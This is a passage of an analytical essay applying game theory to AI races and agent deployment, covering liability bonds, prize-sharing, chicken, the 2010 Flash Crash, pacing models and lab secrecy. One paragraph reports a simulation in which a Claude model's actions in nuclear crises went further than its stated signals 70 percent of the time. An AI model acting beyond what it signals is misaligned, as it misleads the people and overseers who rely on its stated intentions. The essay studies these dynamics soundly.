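Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is a private liability that falls on the leader alone, so it doesn't cancel out. Before deploying, a developer would place money in escrow or issue a catastrophe bond, a security whose holders lose their money if a specified event occurs. The developer would forfeit the money if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. It would have to forfeit the money before any catastrophe, because afterwards there might be nobody left to collect it.

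Tan calculates that the liability should be 2D, twice the loss to each player. The leader's own loss cancels out when it compares leading with following, so the liability has to cover that loss as well as the follower's. In the example, a liability of 2,000 raises the value at which a player deploys from 11 to 233, the best level for the two players together.

In the formula, the leader pays only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, which has a 10 percent chance. As Tan describes the scheme, though, a developer without a certificate forfeits the money whether or not anything goes wrong. Because this penalty is certain, it can be much smaller. Here, 200 would have the same effect on an uncertified deployment as a 10 percent chance of paying 2,000.

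Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. The scheme is better suited to severe but survivable disasters, though a smaller liability would still delay deployment somewhat. It also needs an authority that can make the leader pay. A government could force a company to pay, but no authority could force the United States or China. A player that expects total dominance might also consider it worth even a huge forfeit.

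The second remedy is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, an agreement to distribute very large profits from AI. If the follower gets more, coming second is less frightening. The share that brings deployment to the best level for both players is

k = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the example, this is about 48 percent, but with a milder disaster, where D is 10, it would be only 8 percent. When the possible loss far exceeds the cost of deployment, the players have to split the prize almost equally. The same remedy works in Abraham and colleagues' model, where raising B towards A reduces the gain from accelerating.

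At exactly 50 percent, nobody wants to lead, because the follower receives as much as the leader without paying the cost of deployment. Each player waits for the other, even if the AGI is valuable and almost certainly safe. Tan regards some extra delay as useful protection, because nobody knows the true values of D and π, and a delay does less harm than extinction. A harder problem is whether the winner would keep its promise to share. If AGI gives one country power over all the others, they can't make it hand over half the proceeds. Prize-sharing is most believable when the winner's advantage is limited, but the players need it less then.

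Tan considers the two remedies complementary because liability raises the cost of unsafe deployment and sharing reduces the reward for going first. They also help when players don't trust each other. A large enough penalty for the leader works even if each player expects the other to deploy, whereas a warning about the size of the catastrophe helps only if joint restraint is still possible.

### From one AGI to many agents

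The cancellation effect occurs only if the first deployment determines the risk for everyone. That is plausible for a single superintelligence but usually wrong for agents, because each new agent with access to real systems can also fail.

With thousands of deployers, however, each one adds so little to the risk that the shared harm barely affects its decision. Suppose 10,000 shops use agents, and each shop's agent adds a one-in-a-million chance per year of an outage in a payment system they all depend on. An outage would cost every shop $1 million. A shop that switches to agents raises its own expected loss by $1 a year, but raises the total for all 10,000 shops by $10,000. If agents are otherwise worth $5,000 a year to each shop, every shop will use them. Each then faces a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000, and is $5,000 a year worse off than if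 none had used agents. This is a prisoner's dilemma with 10,000 players, and it arises even without a winner-take-all prize.

Cooperation may also be harder to arrange for agents than for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about cooperation on superintelligence partly because building it would need enormous data centres that inspectors could distinguish from ordinary civilian computing. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses look almost the same and it will spread through the whole economy. An inspector can't easily see from outside whether a person still approves each step that a firm's software takes.

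Tan suggests that the cancellation effect also applies to autonomous weapons. It would if one army's drones made war equally likely whether or not the other side had them. But if the greatest danger is that two sets of drones will escalate against each other, the second army to deploy adds most of the risk. The size of the catastrophe then still affects its decision and gives it a good reason to keep people in charge of its own drones. The first army may be relying on the second to show this restraint.

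## Checking for chicken and for unequal rivals

An army that sends out autonomous drones and counts on its rival to keep people in charge is playing chicken. This strategy usually makes sense only if two sets of agents do far more damage when both are deployed than they would separately.

The additive model of the two retailers leaves out this kind of damage. Let h be the interaction harm, an extra loss that each side suffers only when both use agents. It lowers only P, the payoff for joint deployment. A side whose rival has deployed then compares l with n + h instead of n. In the prisoner's dilemma market, g and l were both 6 and n was 3. If h is 5, joint deployment gives each shop −9 instead of −4. A shop that holds back alone gets −7, so it no longer wants to follow its rival. In this market, the game becomes chicken whenever h is above 3.

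The drone scenario from *GT-HarmBench* would also be a game of chicken if the minister feared misfires between two fleets more than the rival's lead in the air.

### A sale that fed on its own volume

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a well-documented case of automated systems making each other more dangerous. US traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe when an investment firm set an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. In the statement *Crash Cart* (2010), Chilton, a commissioner of the agency that regulates futures, valued the contracts at more than $4 billion.

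WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the algorithm sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The whole sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the firm had combined manual trading with algorithms that also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

Volume was a poor guide to how many people wanted to buy. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and try not to hold much for long. They soon resold the contracts, often to each other, and every resale counted as volume. Suppose investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, and the 9 percent rule adds 900. If high-frequency traders then resell the same contracts until volume reaches 30,000, the rule adds 2,700, although no new buyers have arrived.

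In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the regulators' report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fall spread from futures to shares because other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares against them.

None of this required a malfunction. The selling algorithm followed its rule. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared that day's trades with those of the previous three days and found that the high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. Someone testing either program alone might have found nothing wrong with it.

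The trading firms, though, probably weren't playing chicken. High-frequency traders rarely held more than 3,000 contracts at a time, so most of the loss fell on other people, and a firm had little reason to switch off its program just because others were running theirs. Interaction harm produces chicken only when it falls on the players themselves, as it would on two armies whose drones start a battle.

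### Why chicken rewards commitment

In chicken, a player does best by doing the opposite of what it expects its rival to do, as W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* explains. So a player wins if it convinces its rival that it will deploy no matter what. In his 1971 article, Snyder wrote that in chicken a player that wants to be believed has to inspire fear, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it has to inspire trust.

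In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make an offer absolutely binding. The first person to make such an offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. Being free to choose is a disadvantage here, because the person who can still prevent a breakdown has to give way.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter on nuclear deterrence, Schelling compares this to a legal doctrine about accidents. The law may hold responsible whichever driver had the "last clear chance" to avoid the collision. In a confrontation that both sides dread, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves that last chance to the other. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so the enemy has to decide whether to keep advancing towards soldiers who have to fight.

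Handing the decision to somebody else can work the same way. Schelling notes that a negotiator gains strength from instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, provided the other side can see this. He was writing about human negotiators, but a fleet of drones with orders to return fire and no means of recall would also have instructions that can't be changed. Governments have tried cruder versions. In 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". A Norwegian directive from 1949 told officers to mobilise after an attack with or without orders, and to assume that any order to stop was false. Schelling thinks the directive was mainly meant to support discipline and morale, but points out that such arrangements can also deter an enemy who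 knows about them, and can be quite dangerous.

An agent may also be immune to threats. Schelling observes that a threat can't work on someone who can't hear it, understand it or control himself, and that people probably won't bother to threaten him. A drone with no instructions for dealing with an ultimatum is immune in the same way.

Insurance can give a company a similar advantage. Schelling suggests, not very seriously, that the right of way on a road should go to the first driver who is fully and visibly insured against everything. That driver has no reason to avoid a crash, so the other must yield. The other driver can't get the same insurance, because no company would sell a second policy once the first driver has one. A shop whose insurer pays for everything its agents break could run them aggressively and leave its competitor to avoid the collision.

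Software is often a weak commitment, because its owner can change it easily and outsiders can't readily inspect it. The American garrison in West Berlin was a stronger one. Its seven thousand troops could not have stopped the Soviet army, but everyone could see them, and their deaths would have made it almost impossible for the United States to stay out of a war. A government that says nobody can recall its drones may have a hidden way to do so. If a rival suspects this, it may deploy its own drones anyway, and a government that was telling the truth will have given up control without deterring the rival.

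The agent's behaviour may also be hard for a rival to predict. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played leaders in simulated nuclear crises and signalled their intentions before acting. At low levels of escalation, a Claude model's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. At middle levels, its actions went further than its signals 70 percent of the time. A rival that had learned to rely on its signals in small disputes would have been badly misled in a serious one. These were simulations, but they are a reason to doubt that an agent will carry out exactly the threat its owner intended.

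### When both sides commit

Schelling then has the two bargainers communicate by letter. A commitment binds the writer once it is signed, but the other party doesn't learn of it until the letter arrives. If both have signed by then, they are bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale. In chicken, two such commitments lead both sides to deploy.

The risk that both players commit may not be enough to stop either from committing. Take the market in which a lone deployer gets 3, a lone restrainer −7 and two deployers −9 each. Suppose a shop sees a 50 percent chance that its rival has already made an irreversible commitment to agents, and expects it to restrain otherwise. The shop's expected payoff is −3 if it commits and −3.5 if it holds back. It therefore commits, and if its rival reasons the same way, both get −9. The shop would hold back only if it put the chance above 60 percent.

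Clifton discusses such "commitment races" between AI systems, or between the people who oversee them, and asks when transparency would help. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device while the rival is still building it. But transparency can also make commitments more tempting, because a driver has less reason to throw away the steering wheel if nobody can see it happen. Inspection seems most useful when it reveals a plan the owner can still cancel. If it only confirms that the owner has lost control, it is too late to prevent that commitment, though it can still prevent the other side from making one.

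### A frontrunner and a laggard

The rivals so far have been alike. In the model that Roussel and colleagues published in May 2026, one state can be ahead, and four variables determine whether each state races towards artificial superintelligence or pauses to make it as safe as possible:

- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and other resources. It is 0 when the states are equal.
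- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a state that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. If C is 2, losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, represents doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas, it makes both the frontrunner's lead and the extra speed from racing count for less.

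If a pausing state wins, its system is certain to be safe, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues chose this figure after looking at surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on this scale. Typical forecasts of human extinction are around 5 percent, so the 15 percent figure is a judgement about a wider range of catastrophes.

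When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/σ)). With σ at 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5. The table lists how large C must be, under the model's formulas, before each state pauses in a winner-takes-all race with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Gap | Frontrunner, if laggard pauses | Frontrunner, if laggard races | Laggard, if frontrunner pauses | Laggard, if frontrunner races |
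|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.3 | pauses at any C | pauses at any C | 3.9 | 17.8 |

Suppose C is 2. Equal states are in the world called Trust, where each pauses if it expects the other to. With a gap of 0.1 between them, they are in Preemption, where the only stable outcome is a race. With a gap of 0.3, they are in Subversion, where the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. If C were 18, both would pause at all three gaps, which is the world called Safe Harmony.

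In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the temptation to cut corners is strongest when one state is slightly ahead, although they describe it as strongest when the states are evenly matched. At a gap of about 0.13, both states race unless C is at least 3.1, whereas at exact equality C only has to reach 1.6. A small lead makes the laggard more desperate but doesn't make the leader secure enough to ignore it.

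More uncertainty makes restraint easier. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller prize for winning also lowers them.

Two of the model's assumptions may not hold. The first is that one state always wins, even when both pause, so a joint pause ends with one of them owning a safe superintelligence. A real moratorium might end with nobody having one, which would be worth less to a state that expected to win. The second is that risk is tied to speed, so raising the danger of racing from 15 to 30 percent also doubles the head start that racing brings. For equal states, C then needs to be only 0.6 for a state to pause when its rival pauses, but about 21 for it to pause when its rival races. Racing could be more dangerous without being faster, and then the second threshold would not rise this way.

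### Why a frontrunner's pause isn't chicken

At a gap of 0.3, the frontrunner has a 95 percent chance of winning if both states pause. If it pauses while the laggard races, it still has an 82 percent chance. Racing too would raise that to 95 percent, but with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. With C = 2, the frontrunner's payoff against a racing laggard is 0.76 if it pauses and 0.51 if it races.

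The laggard has a 5 percent chance of winning if both pause and an 18 percent chance if it races alone, so racing raises its payoff from 0.05 to 0.10. Because the laggard will probably lose even then, the overall risk of catastrophe is less than 3 percent, compared with 15 percent if both raced.

This game is not chicken, even though one side races and the other pauses. In chicken, the side that pauses would race if it expected its rival to pause, but this frontrunner would pause even if the laggard did too. Committing to race would also lower the frontrunner's payoff from 0.76 to 0.51, because the laggard would still race. Against a racing frontrunner, the laggard gets −0.26 from racing and −0.29 from pausing.

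Chicken can't occur in this model, because a state that would race against a pausing rival would also race against a racing one. Only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, so the risk never exceeds 15 percent when both states race, and their racing together adds no harm that would make the second state hold back. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing state might go on to build its own superintelligence, and a version of the model that included this could produce chicken.

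The nearest equivalent to Subversion with agents is a large retailer that keeps human approval while a struggling newcomer lets agents run its site. The large retailer has loyal customers and a lot to lose from a bad patch, but the newcomer has few customers either way. Neither is bluffing, and a threat by the large retailer to adopt agents would be unlikely to deter a newcomer with so little to lose. The comparison is limited, because no single patch decides who wins the whole market, and damage from the newcomer's agents may never reach the large retailer.

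### One side's prisoner's dilemma, the other's stag hunt

When the gap is 0.1 and C is still 2, the two states rank the outcomes differently. The first number in each cell is the frontrunner's payoff.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontrunner pauses** | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.19, 0.34 |
| **Frontrunner races** | 0.51, −0.20 | 0.32, −0.07 |

The frontrunner is in a stag hunt. It likes a joint pause best, but if the laggard races, the frontrunner prefers to race too, which gives it 0.32 instead of 0.19. The laggard is in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives it 0.34 instead of 0.27 if the frontrunner pauses, and −0.07 instead of −0.20 if the frontrunner races.

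The laggard therefore races whatever the frontrunner does. The frontrunner can predict this, so it races too. Joint racing is the only equilibrium, although a joint pause would be better for the frontrunner by 0.41 and for the laggard by 0.34. One player with prisoner's dilemma payoffs is enough to prevent restraint, and assuring that player that its rival will pause doesn't help.

The laggard gains about 0.07 by racing against a pausing frontrunner, so a transfer worth 0.08, made only if it pauses, would give it the payoffs of a stag hunt. The frontrunner gains 0.41 from a joint pause, so it would still be well ahead after making the transfer. Lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7, so that a state that loses safely gets 0.3 instead of nothing, would also give both states stag hunt payoffs. They would still have to trust each other, and the laggard would have to believe that the winner would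 share.

### When the sides misjudge each other

A government also has to guess how large its rival thinks C is. Suppose the laggard in this example puts C at 3. It would then pause if the frontrunner did, and a joint pause would be stable. But if the frontrunner thinks the laggard puts C at 2, it expects the laggard to race, so it races, and the laggard's best response is to race too. Since the frontrunner predicted this outcome, it can't tell from the race alone that the laggard acted out of fear rather than greed.

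A player can also be wrong about which game its rival is in. In the retailers example, suppose the first shop has the payoffs from the original chicken market and the second has those from the stag hunt market. The first shop would gain a lot by moving before its rival, while the second mainly fears falling behind. No combination of fixed choices is stable, because the first shop wants to do the opposite of what the second does, and the second wants to do the same as the first.

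If the first shop assumes that its rival is also playing chicken, it will commit to agents as early and publicly as it can. It expects the other shop to back down, which would give it a payoff of 3. But falling behind would be worse for the other shop than deploying, so it deploys too, and each gets −4. The first shop would have done better to commit to restraint, because the second would have matched it and both would have got 0.

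A show of strength can start a race with a frightened rival, but the opposite mistake can leave the second shop even worse off. If it assumes that the first shop only needs reassurance when the first is in fact greedy, it may promise to keep its engineers in charge whatever happens. The first shop then takes advantage by deploying and gets 3, and the second gets −7.

A clear warning can also fail. In 1950, China tried to warn the United States that it would fight rather than let American forces occupy all of North Korea. The Americans missed the message, misunderstood it or didn't believe it. Schelling is unsure what the Americans would have done if they had understood, but he is confident that they would not have left their forces so exposed as they advanced. He counts at least one failure of communication in each direction that year, since the communist side also seems to have misjudged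 whether the United States would defend South Korea.

A similar misreading may be possible today. A reader commenting on *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argued that the race to superintelligence is mostly an American idea, and that China cares more about spreading cheap models widely and using AI in industry. If so, a threat to win the race would do little to change China's plans, and might even persuade Chinese leaders to join the race.

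## Testing the answer when the choice is repeated and progress is hidden

Rivals that misjudge each other can correct the mistake if they face the same choice again. The two retailers can reconsider their agents every month, and each can base its next decision on what the other just did. This can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as both retailers care about the future and can see what the other is doing.

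### The threat behind repeated restraint

In the retailers' prisoner's dilemma, a shop that deploys agents alone gets 3 and the other shop gets −7. Each gets 0 if both keep to tools and −4 if both deploy agents. Suppose both are keeping to tools, and each plans to switch to agents for good if the other ever deploys them, a plan game theorists call a grim trigger. A shop that deploys first gets 3 in that round and −4 in every round after it.

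Let δ be the weight a shop gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Deploying doesn't pay if

3 ≤ 4δ / (1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least 3/7, or about 0.43. For any prisoner's dilemma, the required patience is (T − R)/(T − P).

The weight δ covers both impatience and the chance that there won't be a next round. If a shop discounts future profits by 10 percent a round and has a 50 percent chance of surviving to the next, its δ is 0.45, which is barely enough to sustain restraint. A shop that is about to run out of cash will probably deploy, however severe the threat.

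Deploying in every round is also an equilibrium, because a shop that expects the other to deploy forever does best by deploying too. Repetition therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt in which each shop chooses a long-term plan. If δ is 0.5, a shop must be 75 percent sure that the other is following the grim trigger, rather than deploying every time, to follow it too. If δ is 0.9, it needs to be only about 8 percent sure.

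The shops must be willing to carry out the threat. In chicken, a threat of permanent joint deployment isn't believable, because a shop whose rival has deployed would rather hold back. The shops could instead agree that whoever deploys first must hold back in every later round while the other uses agents. The offender would then get 3 once and −2 in each later round, so restraint would hold only if δ were at least 0.6.

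### When the game has an end

A known last round destroys this arrangement. If both shops know that they will close after 12 rounds, neither can punish the other after round 12, so both deploy in that round. Nothing they do in round 11 can change what happens in round 12, so both deploy in round 11 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both deploy from the start. An uncertain end does less damage, because a shop that deploys today may still be punished in a later round.

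A decisive advantage can also end the game. Suppose δ is 0.6, which is normally enough for restraint, but deploying alone for one round might bankrupt the other shop. The survivor would then keep earning 3 a round, with no rival left to punish it. Restraint fails once the chance of bankrupting the rival exceeds about 29 percent.

For countries racing to build AGI, the decisive event would be its arrival. Abraham and colleagues extend their race model to an unlimited number of rounds, in which two countries repeatedly choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. With probability p, nobody develops AGI in a given round, and the countries receive interim returns from ordinary progress:

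- C each if both keep to the baseline pace
- D each if both accelerate
- F for a country that accelerates alone, and E for the one it leaves behind

With probability 1 − p, one country develops AGI, the game ends, and both countries receive the payoffs of the single-round model. In that model, A is the payoff for coming first, B is the payoff for coming second, x is a slower country's chance of coming first, and c is the shared loss if either country accelerates.

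If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it, joint restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

In the earlier example, accelerating alone was worth 16 and the shared loss was 10, a net gain of 6. If p is 0.9, C must be larger than F by at least 0.67 for restraint to last, so a lone accelerator would have to earn less from ordinary progress than it would by holding back. That might happen if rushed products kept failing. But if the interim returns also form a prisoner's dilemma, such as C = 2, D = 1, E = 0 and F = 3, then F is larger than C and the condition fails whatever p is.

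The result changes if the countries can respond to each other with a grim trigger. The condition, rearranged, becomes

c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

With the same numbers, restraint is now an equilibrium when p is above about 0.38, so it can hold even if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is as high as about 62 percent. Most of the improvement comes from the shared loss. A country that accelerates first gets a one-round head start, which helps only if AGI arrives in that round. After that, both countries accelerate until AGI arrives, so the country that accelerated first is certain to suffer the loss of 10.

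Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that p may change as knowledge accumulates. If both countries in this example knew when p would fall below 0.38, they would accelerate on that date, and restraint would unravel backwards from there, as it does in a repeated game with a known last round. In most markets, the use of agents has no such final event, so p is close to 1. The condition then reduces to C > D, meaning that both sides prefer joint restraint to joint deployment.

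### Preemption and accumulating risk

Repetition makes the rivalry worse in Root's model, where the United States and China sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth. Root extends the single-round game with repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough could make possible, and preemptive strikes. Each addition gives the two countries stronger reasons to compete and makes the situation less stable.

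Repetition could make restraint harder for a country that cares about the future, because it gives a rival more chances of a breakthrough. Suppose the country would lose 5 by striking the rival's laboratories and 60 if the rival made a breakthrough, which has a 2 percent chance of happening in each round. The expected loss from waiting one round is only 1.2. Over ten rounds, the chance of a breakthrough rises to 18 percent and the expected loss to 11, so a country that looks that far ahead would strike now.

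In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In this example, resilience would make a breakthrough less damaging. If the country lost 20 from a breakthrough instead of 60, its expected loss over ten rounds would be less than 4, and a strike would no longer be worthwhile.

In the last version of Root's model, the dangers of misuse, loss of control and proliferation accumulate as the race goes on. This could give the two countries a reason to cooperate to keep dangerous systems from spreading.

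### A race against a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how accumulating risk affects two rival firms that can respond to each other. At any moment, each firm can set its speed anywhere from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. Safety, which could mean alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed u between 0 and 1.

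There is no danger while neither firm's capability exceeds the safety threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, or rate at which disasters occur, depends on how far the leader is above the threshold and doesn't fall as that distance grows. Even if development pauses, the existing technology remains risky until safety catches up.

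A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, called pacing, the firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader may slow down and wait. Once the firms are level at the threshold, both advance at speed u.

Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is with the actual, changing hazard. Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − u. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − u)(α − β), and if only one does, its profits grow faster by (1 − u)α. These two amounts divide the results into three regions:

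- If the effective hazard is below (1 − u)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − u)(α − β) and (1 − u)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − u)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

The table uses the values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations (α = 2, β = 1, u = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3), with a hazard that is constant above the threshold. The four payoffs are what each firm would get if both had to choose permanently between racing and pacing (restraint).

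| Effective hazard | T | R | P | S | Game if the choice is permanent | Result if firms can respond at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing or pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.22 | Stag hunt | Only pacing |

In the first row, both firms prefer a race, so no threat can make them hold back. But their payoffs include only lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted any of society's losses.

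In the middle row, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma if the firms' choices were permanent, but when firms can respond at once there is a second equilibrium in which both pace. If one firm starts racing, the other does too before the first can build a lead, so the first gets the payoff for a joint race (0.34) instead of the temptation payoff (0.42). Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing can last in this region exactly when both firms prefer it to a joint race.

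The leader's best choice still depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example, the leader is at the safety threshold and its rival is slightly behind. If the rival will pace once it catches up, the leader can slow down and both remain safe. But if the rival will always race, slowing down for a while gives the leader a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately.

In the last row, racing at all times is unstable because a leader can remove the danger by slowing to the threshold, as long as it remains ahead. A firm level with a racing rival can't do this.

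*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a bleaker result for firms that can't respond to each other. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the market is large enough, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### What faster safety research does

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier because firms give up less speed by waiting for it. If u rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the two cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.3, where only racing was stable before, pacing is now stable too. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is still stable but racing no longer is.

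Fudenberg and Koh find that better safety research favours pacing overall, assuming that the hazard rises no faster as the leader gets further from the threshold. Better safety research makes racing less dangerous, since the leader pulls away from the threshold more slowly, but this encourages racing less than the lost speed advantage discourages it. A higher hazard also favours pacing. So does patience if the hazard increases during a race, because patient firms care more about the greater danger later on.

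When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. If safety starts far behind, the leader races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth with the danger still present.

The model is about capability, but firms could pace the freedom they give their agents in a similar way. The threshold would then be the set of tasks on which engineers can reliably notice and undo an agent's mistakes. A retailer might let its agent change product descriptions now and install patches once the retailer has better monitoring. The model's treatment of disaster fits such firms less well, since an agent's mistake at one shop would rarely ruin its competitor.

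### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

In another version of the model, a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed period, L, before it deploys the new technology. A firm that secretly races during that period builds a lead of (1 − u)L. Once its rival finds out and starts racing, the rival can't close the gap, because both firms are then moving at full speed.

Hidden progress matters most in the middle region. At low hazards, pacing fails even if the delay is very short. At high hazards, pacing can last whatever the delay, because racing alone brings no gain even if the rival never responds. In between, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough. With the values in the table, the longest such delay is about 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. If a unit were one year, these would be about seven months and one month. The example isn't fitted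 to real firms, but it shows that restraint can withstand much less secrecy when the danger is only moderate.

Secrecy can also keep firms in a race that both want to stop. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that advance until they stop for good, where each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the delay is too long on average, racing forever becomes an equilibrium and disaster is certain. In one example, this happens when the average delay is more than 15 units of time.

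If the firms distrust each other, a small improvement in monitoring could be worse than none. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. With an average delay of three units before a firm learns that its rival has stopped, both can agree to stop at the same moment. With a delay of one unit, each would lose so little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped that neither stops, and the agreement collapses. With a delay of half a unit, a firm can risk stopping first, because a willing rival will soon notice and do the same.

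### How much AI developers can hide

Labs already hold some models for several months before releasing them. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's published charts include internal models from August, September and November 2026, none of which had been released by 5 December. The research group Epoch AI found that the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. That gap was 8 points on its capability index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A lab that kept its best model secret for four months might gain a lead of about that size.

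The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the delay to grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues that a public release requires safeguards, legal work and training for ordinary uses, none of which a lab needs if its own researchers are the only users. With faster progress, a delay of the same length also hides a larger gain in capability. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that employees at the two companies fear some unreleased models are too unsafe for the public. Those models could still work as agents inside the companies.

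For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored those models. Any company could have withdrawn without the public being told, so a competitor couldn't have treated a company's absence from the report as a sign that it had something to hide.

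Openness can also help a rival catch up. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) still gives its main conclusions about risk, but a competitor has to trust METR's judgement.

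Published measurements can miss the progress that matters most for agents. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released figures for pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to do tasks such as writing code. So two labs could report the same loss while one had a much better agent. Even released models are getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

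A measure of how well a company oversees its agents would be more useful to a rival checking for restraint. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes one, along with measures of how much AI research AI systems do themselves and how the company uses its computing power.

### Which agents a rival can see

Rivals can see some uses of agents much sooner than others. The delays in this table are rough guesses.

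| Deployment | What a rival can see | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on public sale | The product itself | Days |
| Agents for selected customers | Announcements and whatever customers pass on | Weeks or months |
| Agents in a developer's own research | Little until the next release | Months |
| Agents running a shop's website | Prices, new features and failures, but not who approved them | Months |
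| Drones that can strike without approval | The drones, but not whether a person must approve a strike | Possibly until a battle |

In the first five months of 2026, developers offered several models, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, only to chosen organisations, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. A competitor would know that such a model existed but might not be able to test it.

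Failures are an unreliable way to discover hidden agents. OpenAI was slow to discover the Medicare breach, and a competitor without access to its records would probably have taken longer. If a retailer notices that the other shop now patches its site at three in the morning, the shop could be using an agent, but it could equally have hired a night shift.

Two patient shops can still tolerate long delays. If a shop can use agents secretly for k rounds before the other responds, the condition for restraint in their prisoner's dilemma becomes δᵏ ≥ 3/7. Restraint can survive a delay of eight rounds when δ is 0.9, but only two when δ is 0.7. The secret lead also does less lasting damage than in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the other shop can rent the same agent and catch up.

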